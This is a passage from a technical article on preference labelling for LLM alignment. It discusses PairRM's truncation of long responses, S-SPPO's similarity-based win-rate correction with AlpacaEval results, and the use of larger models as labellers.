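Long responses are also a problem for PairRM. At about four characters per token, the average response from Snorkel's model has roughly 680 tokens. PairRM's total limit of 2,048 tokens fits two of these only if the prompt is shorter than about 690 tokens. The fixed limit of 412 tokens per response would cut off the last 40% of each one. DPO would still train on the whole text and could reinforce a mistake in the part that was cut off. It is unclear how often truncation changed the labels in these experiments.

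### Near-certain verdicts on similar responses

The S-SPPO paper compares PairRM's verdicts with how similar the two responses are in meaning, and finds that PairRM often strongly prefers one of two responses that mean almost the same thing. SPPO trains each response towards a target based on its win rate, so such a verdict produces a large update even though there may be nothing to learn.

Part of the overconfidence may come from how SPPO uses PairRM. It treats PairRM's output as a preference score, although PairRanker's loss suggests that the output is about twice as large as that score. Halving the output would correct the scale but wouldn't help with pairs that PairRM ranks incorrectly.

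*S-SPPO* describes two corrections. The first moves the estimated win rate $\hat P$ towards one half when the winner and loser are similar:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big)$$

$S$ is the similarity between vectors that a separate embedding model computes for the two responses, with negative values set to zero. The default embedding model has only 22.7 million parameters. With five responses, the highest possible win rate is 0.9, because each response ties with itself. If the similarity is 0.95, the correction lowers that maximum to 0.52.

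This correction mainly changes how much weight each pair gets in training. *S-SPPO* uses a step size of 1,000, so a win rate of 0.9 sets a target of raising the response's log-probability by 400. A response that starts at −100 can't reach that target, because a log-probability can't exceed zero. The policy never gets near the target, so the target's size mostly determines how hard training pushes. The correction cuts the target to 20, which gives the pair about a twentieth of its original influence.

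The second correction adds a penalty to the loss when the policy's own final hidden vectors for the two responses point in similar directions, which pushes the vectors apart. The S-SPPO team worried that weaker training signals would otherwise make the policy represent different responses in nearly the same way.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, with about 60,000 prompts in total. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

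| Corrections | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (SPPO) | 35.69% | 42.24% | 44.79% |
| Adjusted win rates | 38.39% | 43.91% | 46.16% |
| Separated vectors | 37.01% | 43.79% | 45.20% |
| Both (S-SPPO) | 38.18% | 44.77% | 47.46% |

The final improvement over SPPO is 2.7 points. With AlpacaEval's older judge settings, it is 2.2 points, from 38.77% to 40.95%. Two other embedding models also had final results above SPPO's, at 46.9% and 47.7%, so the gain probably isn't due to a single lucky run.

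However, the SPPO row comes from models that Wu and colleagues released, rather than from a run of the S-SPPO team's own code with both corrections switched off, so some of the improvement could come from other differences in training. The claim that S-SPPO prevents a "severe performance collapse" is also too strong. SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell from 31.0% to 29.8% over three rounds, and Meng and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of about ±2 points for similar scores on that benchmark.

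Responses with similar meanings can still differ greatly in quality. Two solutions to 17 × 24 may differ only in their final answers, 408 and 398, and the correction would then suppress a useful label. The S-SPPO paper acknowledges this risk and points out that the correction can weaken an update but never reverse it. S-SPPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K against 78.2% for SPPO. This is reassuring, but the difference is too small to show an improvement.

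### What recent work uses instead

Many recent labellers are much larger than PairRM. *Random Is Hard to Beat* uses one language model to label pairs and another to evaluate the trained policy. As labellers, Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. How well Llama and Mistral replaced GPT-4o depended partly on the opponent used in the evaluation. The policy trained on Llama's labels kept 62% of its gain when the opponent was GPT-4o, but only 45% when it was GPT-4-0613. With GPT-4-0613 as the opponent, the policy trained on Mistral's labels did as well as the one trained on GPT-4o's.

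A strong labeller can make the evaluation less trustworthy. Tsai and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues that found judges favour models trained on data from a related model. The average bias score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when two different models from the same family did so.

Developers can also train their own labeller. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version of the loop that fits a preference model to existing comparisons, then uses it to pick the most and least preferred responses. In the paper's experiments, this iterative version of DPO consistently beat training on a fixed dataset, but it required repeated generation and labelling.

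PairRM still appears in 2026 studies, as the labeller in *S-SPPO* and as one of the preference models that Hosseini and colleagues use to choose among samples. *S-SPPO* justifies the choice on the grounds that comparing every pair with a 100-billion-parameter model would take too much compute. That is a good argument against very large pairwise judges, but a much weaker one against an 8-billion-parameter scalar model such as ArmoRM, which needs only five passes to score five responses and about two and a half times PairRM's compute.
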